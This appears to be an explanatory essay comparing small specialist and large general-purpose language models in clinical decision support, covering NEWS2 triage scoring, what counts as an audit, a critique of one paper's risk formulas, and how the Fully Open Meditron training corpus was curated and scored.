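# Small curated specialist AI models and general-purpose models in clinical decision support: auditability and trust

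## What small, curated, specialist and auditable mean in clinical AI

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision about care. Some of these tools are simple enough to print on a card, but a growing share run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate text. Their use has led to a dispute over which kind of model medicine should use. One side wants specialist models, which are built or adapted for medicine or for a single medical task. It wants them to be small and trained on material that experts chose, arguing that people could then inspect them and have grounds to trust them. The other side prefers general-purpose models, which are large and trained on broad data for many kinds of task, and cites their test scores.

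Part of the disagreement is about what "specialist" means. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), small specialist models beat much larger general ones at predicting what happens to hospital patients. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, is a corresponding author of that paper. He and other colleagues also ran the comparison at the centre of the dispute that *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes, in which general models beat two specialist products at answering medical questions. These results don't contradict each other, because the specialists in the 2025 paper are predictive models trained on one health system's notes, while those in the 2026 comparison are commercial products that search medical literature and write an answer.

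### One breathless patient

Suppose a 68-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath. A nurse counts 24 breaths a minute and measures an oxygen saturation of 93% on room air, a systolic blood pressure of 118, a pulse of 104 and a temperature of 37.6°C. She is alert. Does she need treatment immediately, or can she wait?

The simplest form of decision support is a point score. UK hospitals use NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, and its cut-offs fit on a single chart, the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017). The patient's breathing rate scores 2 points, her oxygen saturation 2 and her pulse 1, and everything else scores 0, for a total of 5. That is the threshold for an urgent response in the College's companion chart, *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017). If she had the same readings while on extra oxygen, she would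 score 2 more points, and a total of 7 calls for a team with critical care skills. The scoring chart also has a second oxygen scale, for patients who tend to retain carbon dioxide. On that scale her saturation scores 0, which lowers her original total from 5 to 3, and the recommended response is an ordinary ward-based one. The clinician's choice of scale can therefore change the recommendation, but anyone with the chart can see where that choice affects the score and redo the sum.

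A rule-based program turns such a chart into if-then instructions, most of which the College has already written. In *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), if the total is 5 or more, the nurse immediately informs the medical team and requests an urgent assessment. The College's *Additional guidance* also calls for hourly monitoring and an assessment within 60 minutes. Software could take the readings from the monitor and page the doctor, and an auditor could read every line of code that led to the alert.

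A small fine-tuned language model takes richer input. MedGemma 1.5, a Google model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), handles text and medical images, so it could draft a reading of her triage note and chest X-ray on the hospital's own computers. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) states that nobody should deploy the model without giving it further clinical training. The hospital would first have to train it on examples, perhaps old triage notes with the urgency category a senior nurse assigned to each.

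Jiang and colleagues trained the Lang1 model family on a mixture of their own hospital's records and web text. A Lang1 model would instead return a probability, for example that she will die during this admission. That answers a different question from the nurse's, because a patient with a severe allergic reaction may be very likely to survive and still need immediate treatment.

A doctor could also type the case into a reference tool such as OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI, which searches a medical library and writes an answer with citations. In *Medicine's AI Knowledge War Heats Up*, Wachter describes trying such a tool on a patient with a liver injury and getting a list of likely diagnoses and a list of those most important not to miss. For the breathless woman, a blood clot in the lung would presumably be on the second list. A general-purpose model would offer something similar in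 conversation, using what it learned in training and a web search if the product includes one. Both kinds of tool take no measurements of their own and rely on the details the doctor thinks to include.

### How a language model learns medicine

A language model starts as a very large set of parameters with random values. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is already in it. Keeling (2023), in *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine*, gives the example of a sentence stating the length of the spleen in centimetres, with the figure in inches left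 blank. A model that learns to fill such gaps picks up some anatomy and some unit conversion.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, usually with answers supplied by people. Lang1's developers gave the model an admission note and a multiple-choice question, such as whether the patient would die during the stay. They knew the outcome, so they could correct the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no". Fine-tuning can adjust every parameter or, with much less computation, only a small added set.

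In ordinary use the model's parameters stay fixed. The clinician's question and any accompanying documents form the prompt, and the model produces its answer one token at a time, feeding each token back in before predicting the next. The reference tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine first finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, and the model then writes its answer from them.

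Medical expertise can enter a clinical AI system through its pre-training text, its fine-tuning examples, the library its search engine uses, or written instructions. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) describes a system that uses written instructions. Its developers left a general-purpose model's parameters unchanged and gave it a 19-rule policy distilled from 73 cases. An auditor could read the 19 rules quickly, but reading them wouldn't show how faithfully the underlying model applies them.

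### Four properties that come apart

Small, curated, specialist and open are four separate properties, though people who argue for "small, curated, specialist" models often speak as if all four come together.

Small here means a language model with up to about 8 billion parameters, which a hospital can run on its own machines. The case for small clinical models goes back at least to *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), which compared a clinical model with a larger general one, found similar performance, and stressed the savings in running costs. Developers keep making them, and *CardioLM* (Danu, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues, 2026) presents a multilingual suite for cardiology. Some now add that small models are easier to inspect. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) argues that the internals of a 7-billion-parameter model are easier to probe and explain than those of a model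 with more than 100 billion. Experiments on a small model certainly cost less, but 7 billion parameters are still too many for a person to read, and a small model that its owner doesn't release is harder to examine than a large one that anybody can download.

A specialist model is defined by its purpose and can be large. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, that estimates the chance of events such as organ support or death later in a hospital stay. A specialist product can also run on general-purpose models. Doctorina, a clinical product, has separate "doctor", "assistant" and "references" functions. The source code examined for *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows that the doctor function ran on OpenAI's o3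 and the other two ran on other general-purpose OpenAI models.

Curation means that people with medical expertise selected, corrected or balanced the material, which may be the model's training data or the library it draws on. Marketing tends to blur the two. Wolters Kluwer, the publisher of UpToDate, advertises *UpToDate Expert AI* as "built solely on curated, evidence-based clinical content". According to its brochure, the *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model*, more than 7,600 clinical experts maintain the library, and "multiple large language models", none of them named, write answers from it. This describes a curated library but does not cover what the language models were trained on. The same confusion appears in the medical literature, where *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* lists UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence among tools pre-trained exclusively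 on biomedical literature. The brochure does not support that claim for Expert AI. For OpenEvidence, the evidence is the company's word, as Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) make clear in their library review, *OpenEvidence*. The company refers to "proprietary, medically-specialized AI models" without naming any model they might derive from. Elsevier, which sells a competing tool called ClinicalKey AI, lists "multiple LLMs" on a support page titled *Which large language models (LLMs) does ClinicalKey use?*

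Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but its training data may be secret. A fully open model also comes with its data and code. Most medical models are adaptations of a general base model, so Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Open Meditron*, score the base and the adaptation separately. They count their own adaptation of Google's Gemma 3 as only partially open, even though they published everything they added, because Google never released Gemma's training data.

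Their scoring is a little harsh on MedGemma, whose training data they describe as undisclosed. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists the training datasets in a table, including 182,806 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. But the table does not provide the data itself, and an outsider could not rebuild the model from it.

| System | Small? | Specialist? | Curated by medical experts? | Open? |
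|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B-MeditronFO (from *Fully Open Meditron*) | Yes | Yes | Partly: physicians vetted prompts and samples | Fully |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Yes | Yes | Partly: developers chose and filtered medical datasets | Weights only |
| Lang1 | Yes | Yes | No: hospital notes in bulk, plus web text | Patient notes private |
| gpt-oss-120b | No | No | Undisclosed | Weights only |
| Doctorina 2.1.3 | Undisclosed | Product yes, base models no | Undisclosed for the base models | Base models known but closed |
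| UpToDate Expert AI | Undisclosed | Product yes, base models unnamed | Library yes, training data undisclosed | No |
| OpenEvidence | Undisclosed | Yes, by the company's account | Medical literature, by the company's account | No |

The general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b was not designed for medicine, but it lets outsiders examine more of its workings than either of the two reference tools does. Spichak reports that about 40% of physicians use one of those tools, OpenEvidence, by the company's own estimate.

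### What counts as an audit

The table has no column for "auditable" because auditability depends on the auditor as well as the system. In an audit, someone examines a system against stated criteria and is able to report that it fails them. To judge whether an audit is reassuring, a reader needs to know who the auditor was, what access they had, what they examined, and what result would have counted as failure.

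It can be unclear which system an audit covers. An audit of o3 would not cover Doctorina, which adds instructions to o3 and passes work between several models. OpenEvidence has released four models, according to Healthtech Analytics' *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. One answers in under five seconds and another takes about five minutes, so a doctor who needs a quick answer can learn very little from a good result for the slower model.

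What an auditor can find depends on their access to the system. Martyniuk and McNeil had only user accounts. They could show that the same question about cervical screening returned 13 references the first time and 23 a month later, but they could not learn why. An auditor with access to the model's parameters can investigate further. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) examines the parameter changes that turn a general model into a medical one, and tests which parts of the change account for the better exam scores. The auditor's independence matters as much as access. Spichak mentions a preprint in which OpenEvidence outperformed general models, but OpenEvidence had helped design the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers. The result may still be true, but it is weaker evidence than the same result from an independent group.

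The failure criterion is the easiest part to skip. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned and confirmed none as fabricated. The tool therefore did very well if failure means an invented reference. Lotan and colleagues say they didn't test whether real references support the sentences they are attached to, so the study can't establish whether the tool passes or fails by that criterion.

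The choice of criterion matters even more for the breathless patient. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence's advice on written cases with clinicians' answers. In the clear-cut cases, the tool rated 12.5% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 68% of the cases that belonged at home as more urgent. An auditor worried about missed heart attacks would grade those results differently from one worried about a crowded waiting room. Missed emergencies fell from 25% to none when the cases included objective clinical data, so the verdict also depends on how much information the auditor gives the tool. A model could also pass on its overall score while failing a whole group of patients. Keeling discusses, for example, skin-image models that are less accurate on darker skin.

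### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. Trust is a clinician's willingness to rely on a system. A system is trustworthy if it performs well enough on patients like the one being treated to deserve that reliance.

Companies mostly measure trust. In the brochure for its AI product, Wolters Kluwer reports that 95% of respondents in a September 2024 survey of 11,118 individual subscribers trust UpToDate as a source of clinical information at the point of care. The company announced that product, Expert AI, a year later (Southwick, 2025, *Bringing AI to UpToDate*), so the respondents were rating the library that human experts wrote. They had also chosen to subscribe. Even a survey about Expert AI would only show how doctors feel about it.

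There can be decent reasons for those feelings. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician whom Spichak interviewed, finds OpenEvidence's answers better than those of general models, partly because of its layout and references, but says it would be crazy to follow every recommendation for every patient. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher in the same article, sees too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Both can be right, since references let a doctor check an answer, which is a real advantage over a tool without them, but may also raise the trust of a doctor who never opens one.

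## Whether narrow scope makes a system safer

Many people who prefer specialist models believe that a system with one job will make fewer dangerous mistakes than a system with many. In *Position*, Wasi (2026) tries to prove this with algebra, but the formulas don't support the paper's conclusion that general models are structurally incapable of meeting medicine's demands. The argument rests on three premises, each partly true: medical errors are very harmful, medical data are scarce and mixed, and a model becomes harder to interpret as it grows and takes on more tasks.

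### Costly errors

Suppose a general model does T tasks with accuracy g, a specialist does one task with accuracy s, and every error costs C. Wasi defines their risks as follows:

Risk of the general model = T × (1 − g) × C

Risk of the specialist = (1 − s) × C

Dividing one risk by the other gives T × (1 − g) / (1 − s). C, the harm from an error, appears in both risks and cancels, so the ratio doesn't depend on how serious an error is. Wasi's paper lets C grow towards infinity, because a medical error can kill, and wrongly concludes that the ratio increases without bound.

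The ratio then depends mostly on T, the number of tasks. If a general model handles fifty tasks and is right 98% of the time, and a specialist handles one and is right 95% of the time, the general model makes fewer than half as many errors per case. Yet the formula gives it 50 × 0.02 / 0.05 = 20 times the specialist's risk, because it is being compared with a model that does only one of the fifty tasks. A hospital that needs all fifty would have to buy fifty specialists, and their combined risk would be 50 × 0.05 × C. T then cancels as well, and the ratio falls to 0.4.

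So the comparison depends on which system is more accurate at each task. Wasi assumes that specialist models are, on the grounds that they typically perform better at the task they target. Lang1 did perform better, but the two commercial reference tools did not.

The paper calls this premise "error cost asymmetry", meaning that the seriousness of errors differs between medicine and fields like entertainment. Within medicine, its formulas weight every error equally. For the breathless woman, a long wait with an undetected clot in her lung could be far worse than an unnecessary scan. A single accuracy figure can hide that difference as easily in a narrow triage tool as in a broad one.

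### Scarce and mixed data

The second premise is about variance, a measure of how widely data are spread. Wasi assigns the specialist model only the variance of its own task, and the general model the sum of the variances of all its tasks plus the covariances between every pair of tasks. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

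According to the paper, covariances in medicine are often negative; for example, some genetic markers associated with Alzheimer's disease anti-correlate with markers linked to cancer. It argues that such conflicts amplify noise when a general model trains on everything at once. In the formula, though, a negative covariance lowers the total. If two tasks each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.5, the total is 1 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, because the formula counts the covariance twice, once for each order of the pair. The general model then has the same variance as the specialist, compared with 2 if the covariance were zero.

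The sum is also the wrong quantity because it measures the spread of the tasks' values added together, whereas a general model trains on a pool of separate examples. A more varied pool doesn't necessarily make a model worse. Training on one task can harm performance on another, but developers have to find this out by experiment because they can't infer it from the sign of a correlation between disease markers.

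A shortage of medical data may even favour broad training. As Keeling explains, medical examples are expensive because experts have to label them, so developers of narrow models often train on other data first. To build a detector for malignant nodules on CT scans, they might train a network on a generic collection of images, keep the layers that respond to edges and corners, and retrain only the top layers on nodules. For a rare disease with 200 recorded cases, adjusting a model already trained on millions of other examples is usually more promising than training one from scratch.

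### Interpretability as a formula

For the third premise, Wasi sets interpretability equal to k / (M × T), where M is the model's complexity, T is its number of tasks and k is a constant. Wasi adds that clinical use requires some minimum level of interpretability, but gives no unit for it, no way to estimate k and no experiment in which people tried to interpret models of different sizes. The formula is an assumption, and it has odd consequences. Under it, a triage model's interpretability halves when a hospital starts using the model for a second task, even though none of its parameters has changed.

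No language model is nearly as easy to follow as NEWS2, even a small one that does only one task, though some statistical models are. If fifty language models replace one, an auditor has fifty models to understand.

The paper combines its premises in a "Biomedical Viability Score", which is accuracy times interpretability, divided by risk. The number of tasks now lowers the general model's score twice, once through interpretability and once through risk. A general model with fifty tasks would score 1/2,500 as high as a specialist with the same accuracy and complexity. In the proof's last step, Wasi again lets the penalty for errors go to infinity and concludes that the general model's score falls to zero while the specialist's stays meaningful. But if their accuracies are fixed, both scores fall to zero at the same rate. The specialist's score stays above zero only if its accuracy approaches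 100% fast enough to offset the rising penalty. The paper allows this for specialists but not for general models.

Wasi acknowledges that the paper is conceptual, but it cites supporting results. The most relevant comes from CNS-CLIP, a model co-authored by Oermann and trained on neurosurgery figures and captions. It had the right match among its top five 48.84% of the time, against 18.03% for the general model CLIP, a large gain from specializing.

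The paper's other examples are weaker. Meerkat-7B, a small medical model, beat GPT-3.5 on licensing exams, but GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and those exams cover a wide range of medicine. The paper counts BiomedGPT as a success of specialization but earlier presents it as an example of generalist medical AI. It also claims that fine-tuned models for sepsis triage cut intensive care deaths by 19%, but it cites a systematic review of language models in radiology reporting, which is an unlikely source for a sepsis mortality result. The figure needs a better source before anyone relies on it.

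### Testing a bounded task

Wasi's practical proposal is better than the paper's proof. Wasi wants developers to split clinical work into modules that each do one job, such as scoring sepsis risk or finding the margin of a tumour. The modules would exchange data through standard interfaces, so developers could validate and update each one separately.

A much stronger argument for narrow systems is that people can test a bounded task thoroughly. An auditor can specify the inputs, list the permitted outputs, define failure and collect cases from the kind of patients the tool will be used for. Similarly, under European medical-device rules, the provider must identify a device's intended use before assessing its risks.

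How many cases would the auditor need? Suppose the tool fails on a fraction p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)^n. If the auditor sees no failures, the 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. One failure in those 3,000 cases would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 630.

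Fifty tasks therefore need about 150,000 cases, whether one model does them all or fifty models do one each. Testing a general model on 3,000 cases spread across the fifty tasks would limit only its average failure rate over that particular mix. Each task would get 60 cases, and passing all of them would show only that the failure rate on that task is below 5%. A model that failed at a task 2% of the time would still have about a 30% chance of passing all 60.

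Even 3,000 cases can be weaker evidence than they seem. Patients from one hospital during one flu season are too alike to count as independent evidence about other hospitals or seasons. In an audit for missed emergencies, only emergencies count towards the total. If one arrival in twenty is a true emergency, the auditor has to review about 60,000 arrivals to find 3,000 emergencies, and then establish the right answer for each.

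Narrow tools are easier to retest after an update. If a developer updates one of fifty separate tools, the auditor can repeat just the 3,000 cases for that tool. Updating a general model that does all fifty tasks could make any of them worse, so a full retest takes 150,000 cases. A fault in the general model can also affect every task. Fifty specialists fine-tuned from the same base model may share its faults too.

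The other advantage is that a narrow tool has a finite list of tasks. Doctors can ask a chatbot anything, so an auditor can't list every task it might face or collect test cases for each. But an auditor needs the product to be narrow, and the model inside it can still be general. A hospital's software could send a general model a fixed question about each patient and accept only a yes, a no or a probability. For example, the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b that estimates a patient's chance of needing organ support is a very large model used for a narrow task.

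The auditor also needs the product to stay the same after the test, which open models make easier. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* cites an argument by Riedemann, Labonne and Gilbert that open-source models offer the most viable path to approval as medical devices. It explains that such models give more control over the architecture, the source of the training data and the updates, and that hospitals can run them on their own premises. A hospital that holds the parameters of a narrow model can keep using the exact version it tested. It could do the same with a large general model if the model were open and the hospital had the hardware.

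Outsiders can test a closed product's answers, as Martyniuk and McNeil did. EPFL, the Swiss university behind *Fully Open Meditron*, therefore overstates the problem when it says that hidden training data and design choices make independent review "virtually impossible".

### Patients who fall between tools

Testing each tool separately leaves out patients who need several of them. Suppose a breathless woman has heart failure and might also have sepsis. A sepsis tool could recommend giving her a large volume of fluid while a heart failure tool recommends removing fluid. Both tools may have passed tests on patients who had only one of the two conditions.

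Fifty conditions make 1,225 possible pairs. At 3,000 cases a pair, a full test would take nearly 3.7 million cases, and nobody is going to run that on a general model either. A general model can at least consider both conditions together and point out the conflict, but the single-condition tests can't establish whether its advice is then good enough.

A patient may also be outside a tool's scope altogether. A model trained only to score pneumonia on chest X-rays will still return a pneumonia score for an X-ray of a collapsed lung, unless its developers have added a way to reject such images. A low score could be correct but still dangerous, because a clinician might take it as a sign that the lungs are healthy.

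*Can General-Purpose Omnimodels Compete with Specialists?* (2025) examined unfamiliar cases in medical image segmentation, the task of outlining a structure in an image. Specialists did best on images like those they had trained on and on tasks that required fine detail. But on difficult, unfamiliar images, a specialist could fail completely where a general model still produced a usable result, especially when the structure stood out clearly. The paper suggests using the general model as a fallback or second reader, which would require either running it on every image or detecting which images are unusual.

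Adding another specialist model can close a gap, but it takes extra work. *Super-Generalist* (2026) notes that extending a specialist imaging model to a new task often means collecting new annotations and retraining from scratch. For segmentation, experts typically have to label many scans voxel by voxel (a voxel is the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel).

Somebody or something also has to choose the right tool for each patient. *PRISM-Consult* (2025) proposes a panel of small, auditable specialists, because services such as cardiology and psychiatry differ in vocabulary, labelling and speed of decision-making. The proposal depends on the system reliably directing cases to the right specialist, which is a demanding condition. If each specialist fails on 1 case in 1,000 and the router sends 1 case in 100 to the wrong specialist, misrouted patients outnumber the specialists' own failures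 by about ten to one. The router also has to handle every kind of patient, so it needs much of the breadth that the designers removed from the specialists. However, its short list of possible outputs makes it easier to test than a chatbot.

*AI in health care should be built like a care team* (Hudes, 2026) describes a gastroenterologist's experiment with two small models set up like a consult chain, in which one doctor asks another for advice. In a hospital, though, a consult chain normally includes a doctor who remains responsible for the whole patient.

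*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes that general models do much of the coordination. They would break a case into parts and combine the results, while specialist models would interpret images and physiological signals, and clinicians would stay involved in the decision. This division of labour seems sensible, but an auditor would have to test every specialist model and also the general model that assigns their tasks.

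### What broad training carries over

Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT told Spichak that general models "often outperform smaller bespoke models" once they are large and complex enough to take in specialist data. *OpenMedLM*, a 2024 paper, offers some early support. It reports that prompt engineering (careful wording of the instructions) can beat fine-tuning at medical question-answering with open-source models, which suggests that general models already have some medical skill before anyone specializes them.

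Whether a specialist or a general model does better can depend on whether the clinician wants one diagnosis or a list of possibilities. In *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), a 27-billion-parameter MedGemma did well when allowed one guess at the diagnosis, but large general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro were still better at listing possible diagnoses. The list matters in an emergency department, where the most dangerous possibility is often not the most likely one.

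Broad training can also carry over unwanted associations. Keeling imagines a general model fine-tuned to predict violence from psychiatric records. Its earlier training may have linked words such as "resist" and "non-compliance" with violence. Evidence suggests that clinicians use such negative descriptions more often in Black patients' records, so the tool could overestimate the risk those patients pose. Its narrow purpose wouldn't prevent this, and a developer who checked only whether the clinical dataset included enough Black patients could miss the problem.

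Some clinicians choose between the two kinds of system according to the question. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. A drug dose is a narrow question whose answer he can check against a reference, while a case may be tricky because it doesn't fit a familiar category.

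Isaac Kohane, who chairs the Department of Biomedical Informatics at Harvard Medical School and edits the journal *NEJM AI*, has a less clear position on narrow scope. One of his objections in about Digital Health's interview with him, *One Med-AI Won’t Fit All* (2026), is that AI can't pick up cues from posture and body language. That applies to narrow and general systems alike, although the title suggests an argument for specialists. He also raised concerns about values in a lecture reported by Mount Sinai, a New York health system, where he discussed how a broad model will sometimes fail to account for an individual patient's needs. He assigned responsibility for building human values into AI to the clinicians and researchers who use it.

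When an audience member asked whether ethical codes would have to vary by ZIP code, Kohane answered that developers can and should fine-tune models to reflect local differences, according to Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*. His Human Values Project is testing language models in places as different as rural India and American cities to see how closely the models' decisions match those of each community. Specializing models by place requires more testing. If twenty hospitals each fine-tune their own version of a model, an auditor who wants to verify the 1-in-1,000 limit at every hospital needs about 60,000 cases in total for a single task.

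## How experts curate training data

People who fine-tune a model for medicine choose its training data, and their choices can introduce a clinical opinion into every answer the model gives. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues published their training data and prompts along with their models, so outsiders can examine these choices in unusual detail.

### From exam questions to a training corpus

The developers began with the training portions of eight public question sets, 216,719 examples in all. Questions from Indian medical entrance exams make up 84% of these. The rest includes US and Spanish exam questions, a set of questions from across Africa, and health questions from members of the public. The developers converted everything to one conversational format and had a language model label each item by features such as specialty, severity, setting and patient age. Using these labels, they found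 too few cases from poor settings, too few children and older people, and too little open-ended diagnosis.

To fill the gaps, they had gpt-oss-120b write new material. They showed it five existing exam questions at a time and asked for a new one, which produced 214,654 questions. They also gave it clinical practice guidelines, one at a time, and asked for ten multiple-choice cases based strictly on each. That produced 145,681 questions. For the last 24,465 items, they showed it five cases at a time from MOOVE, a project in which clinicians compare models' answers to expert-written cases, and asked for another in the same style. This synthetic material makes up 64% of the final 601,519 examples.

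The paper reports 46,469 guidelines from 16 institutions. At ten questions each, they would have yielded about 465,000 questions. A chart in the same paper shows 16,300 source guidelines, which fits the 145,681 questions much better. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The same model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the worked answers that the new models were trained to imitate. For questions with a known answer, the developers gave it up to eight tries and kept an attempt whose final answer matched. This filter removes wrong answers, but it can keep bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. A model picking at random among five options would have a 1 − 0.8^8, or about 83%, chance of at least one match in eight independent tries, and the matching attempt would enter the corpus with its reasoning. gpt-oss-120b does much better than chance, scoring 88% on the US-style exam questions, so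 most of its worked answers are probably sound. The risk is greatest for the hardest questions. The open-ended MOOVE-style cases have no answer key, so the filter can't check them.

The last step was decontamination, the removal of training material that also appears in the tests. The developers flagged every example that shared a run of eight tokens with a test question, then lined up the two texts and deleted the example if they were similar enough. This catches copies and light paraphrases but, as the developers acknowledge, misses test cases that gpt-oss-120b has retold in new words. The published list of tests also omits HealthBench, which grades free-text answers against physicians' criteria, and the MOOVE test cases. These are the two tests on which the developers claim to outperform MedGemma.

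### What four physicians read and changed

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues describe the corpus as "clinician-audited". Four physicians from their own laboratory, with experience in Europe, the United States and several African settings, read three sampled question-answer pairs for each prompt template. The paper prints three templates, one of which has separate versions for multiple-choice and open-ended questions, so the physicians presumably read nine or twelve of the 384,800 pairs that the prompts went on to produce.

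Twelve pairs are too few to establish much about the rest, since even if all twelve had been flawless, the 95% upper limit on the share of faulty pairs would be 22%. The panel did find faults, and used them to rewrite the prompts. The physicians loosened the rules against "controversial" and "outdated" treatments, which had been excluding care that is still standard where resources are scarce. They required each case to state how the disease progressed and where the patient was. They allowed misleading details in the case descriptions, as in real cases, but required the answers to be strictly evidence-based. They also excluded weak sources such as WikiDoc and phrasing that assumed an American hospital.

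Correcting a prompt affects every question written from it, so a small amount of reading can do much to reduce systematic faults. It does not fix isolated errors, such as a wrong dose in one question out of ten thousand. The paper makes this distinction in its limitations. In effect, the physicians audited the prompts and hardly any of the corpus.

### Who chose the mix

The synthetic MOOVE-style cases are much more urgent than the source cases. Emergency care rises from 15.0% of the source cases to 38.7% of the synthetic ones, and life-threatening illness rises from 8.6% to 31.8%. These synthetic cases are only 4% of the corpus, although the paper's summary of its contributions describes the shift as applying to the whole corpus.

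The much larger set of synthetic exam questions changed even more. Cardiology went from 3.7% to 32.7%, lung medicine from 2.9% to 32.2%, and routine cases fell from 45.6% to 11.7%. Adults went from 35.8% to 84.6%, which is odd for an expansion meant to address a shortage of children and older people. (Some of the rise may come from source questions that gave no age.)

A third of the questions involve the heart. The published prompts ask for realistic cases with a clear timeline and details of place and travel, but none of them asks for emergencies, cardiology or adults. The new mix therefore seems to come largely from what gpt-oss-120b tends to write when asked for a clinical exam question, rather than from a decision by the physicians.

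The paper justifies including more emergencies by saying that decision support matters most there, but that doesn't justify any particular percentage, and the developers didn't set a target. A curator could set one by matching the caseload of the hospitals that will use the model, or by giving extra weight to conditions in which mistakes do the most harm. An auditor could then check the training data against that target.

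The proportions could matter because a model may learn how common something is from how often it appears in training. If 31.8% of the training cases are life-threatening but the true rate is 8.6%, the odds in the training data are about five times too high. A model that learns to estimate the chance of life-threatening illness from these cases, and doesn't correct for the difference, would give a patient whose real chance is 10% an estimate of about 36%. A model that writes free-text advice won't shift by such a predictable amount, but it is worth testing for a tendency to overcall emergencies, because OpenEvidence already rated most of the clear-cut stay-at-home cases as more urgent than they were.

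### Scores before and after

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned six general models on the corpus. In the table, the medical average covers four question sets and HealthBench, and the last column shows results from a test of whether a model follows instructions on things like format.

| Model | Medical average, before → after | Instruction-following, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 47.2 → 53.8 | 64.7 → 41.0 |
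| OLMo-2-32B | 51.5 → 53.2 | 68.6 → 68.2 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 50.7 → 51.4 | 71.7 → 61.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 35.6 → 48.4 | 68.6 → 58.4 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 31.9 → 42.7 | 59.5 → 50.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.6 → 58.6 | 76.3 → 53.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, with Google's medical training (MedGemma) | 57.6 → 60.7 | 76.3 → 72.5 |

Every medical average went up, and the weakest models gained most. A single test accounts for much of the gain in the small models. Apertus-8B's score on questions about research abstracts rose from 37.6% to 75.6%, which contributed 7.6 of the 12.8 points its average gained. It may partly have learned how to answer in the expected form. Gemma 3, the strongest base model, gained about one point.

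The fall in instruction-following matters because a hospital that restricts a model to fixed questions and answers needs it to follow instructions reliably. The developers added some general instruction data to the training mix, which brought Apertus-70B back to 61.9 on that test. They write that this largely preserved the medical gains, which is true for exam questions, but almost all of the improvement on HealthBench disappeared.

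In the main comparison with MedGemma, a language model judged pairs of answers to 12,602 MOOVE prompts. The Gemma-based Meditron model won 58.6% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. MedGemma did better on the exam questions. On HealthBench, the Meditron model scored 58.0 and MedGemma 55.9, but Gemma 3 scored 57.5 with no medical training, so most of the lead existed before training on the new corpus.

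The developers compared the judge with 204 human raters and found that it agreed with the panel a little less than the typical rater did. It was much worse on safety. When clinicians preferred one answer to another, they rated the preferred answer 0.76 points higher for harmlessness on a five-point scale, while the judge's ratings of the two answers differed by 0.03. The paper therefore says that nobody should use the judge to decide whether a model is safe to deploy.

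One published example concerns an unstable 18-year-old at a hospital in Lausanne after a bicycle accident. Both models recommend a CT scan. The judge prefers the Meditron answer partly for its "superior contextual awareness", because it refers to the hospital's advanced dual-energy scanner. The question named the hospital but mentioned no scanners, and the judge had no way to check whether the hospital had this one.

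The developers retrained Apertus-70B several times, leaving out one part of the training data each time, to see which parts mattered. Trained on all the data, the model beat its base version in 79.6% of judged comparisons. Leaving out the public question sets cut that win rate to 73.4% and lowered the medical average by four points. Leaving out the MOOVE-style cases cut the win rate to 75.5% and barely changed the average. Without the guideline questions, the average rose slightly. The developers report no separate score for emergencies, so it is unclear from their results whether the extra emergency cases improved the model's performance on emergencies.

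Changing the teacher, the general-purpose model that writes the training answers, had a larger effect than any of these. When the smaller Qwen3-30B replaced gpt-oss-120b, exam scores rose, but the win rate fell to 41.7%, lower than with no medical training. Experts selected the questions and corrected the prompts, but the win rate depended more on the teacher, whose own training data are secret.

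### Gains and losses from medical fine-tuning

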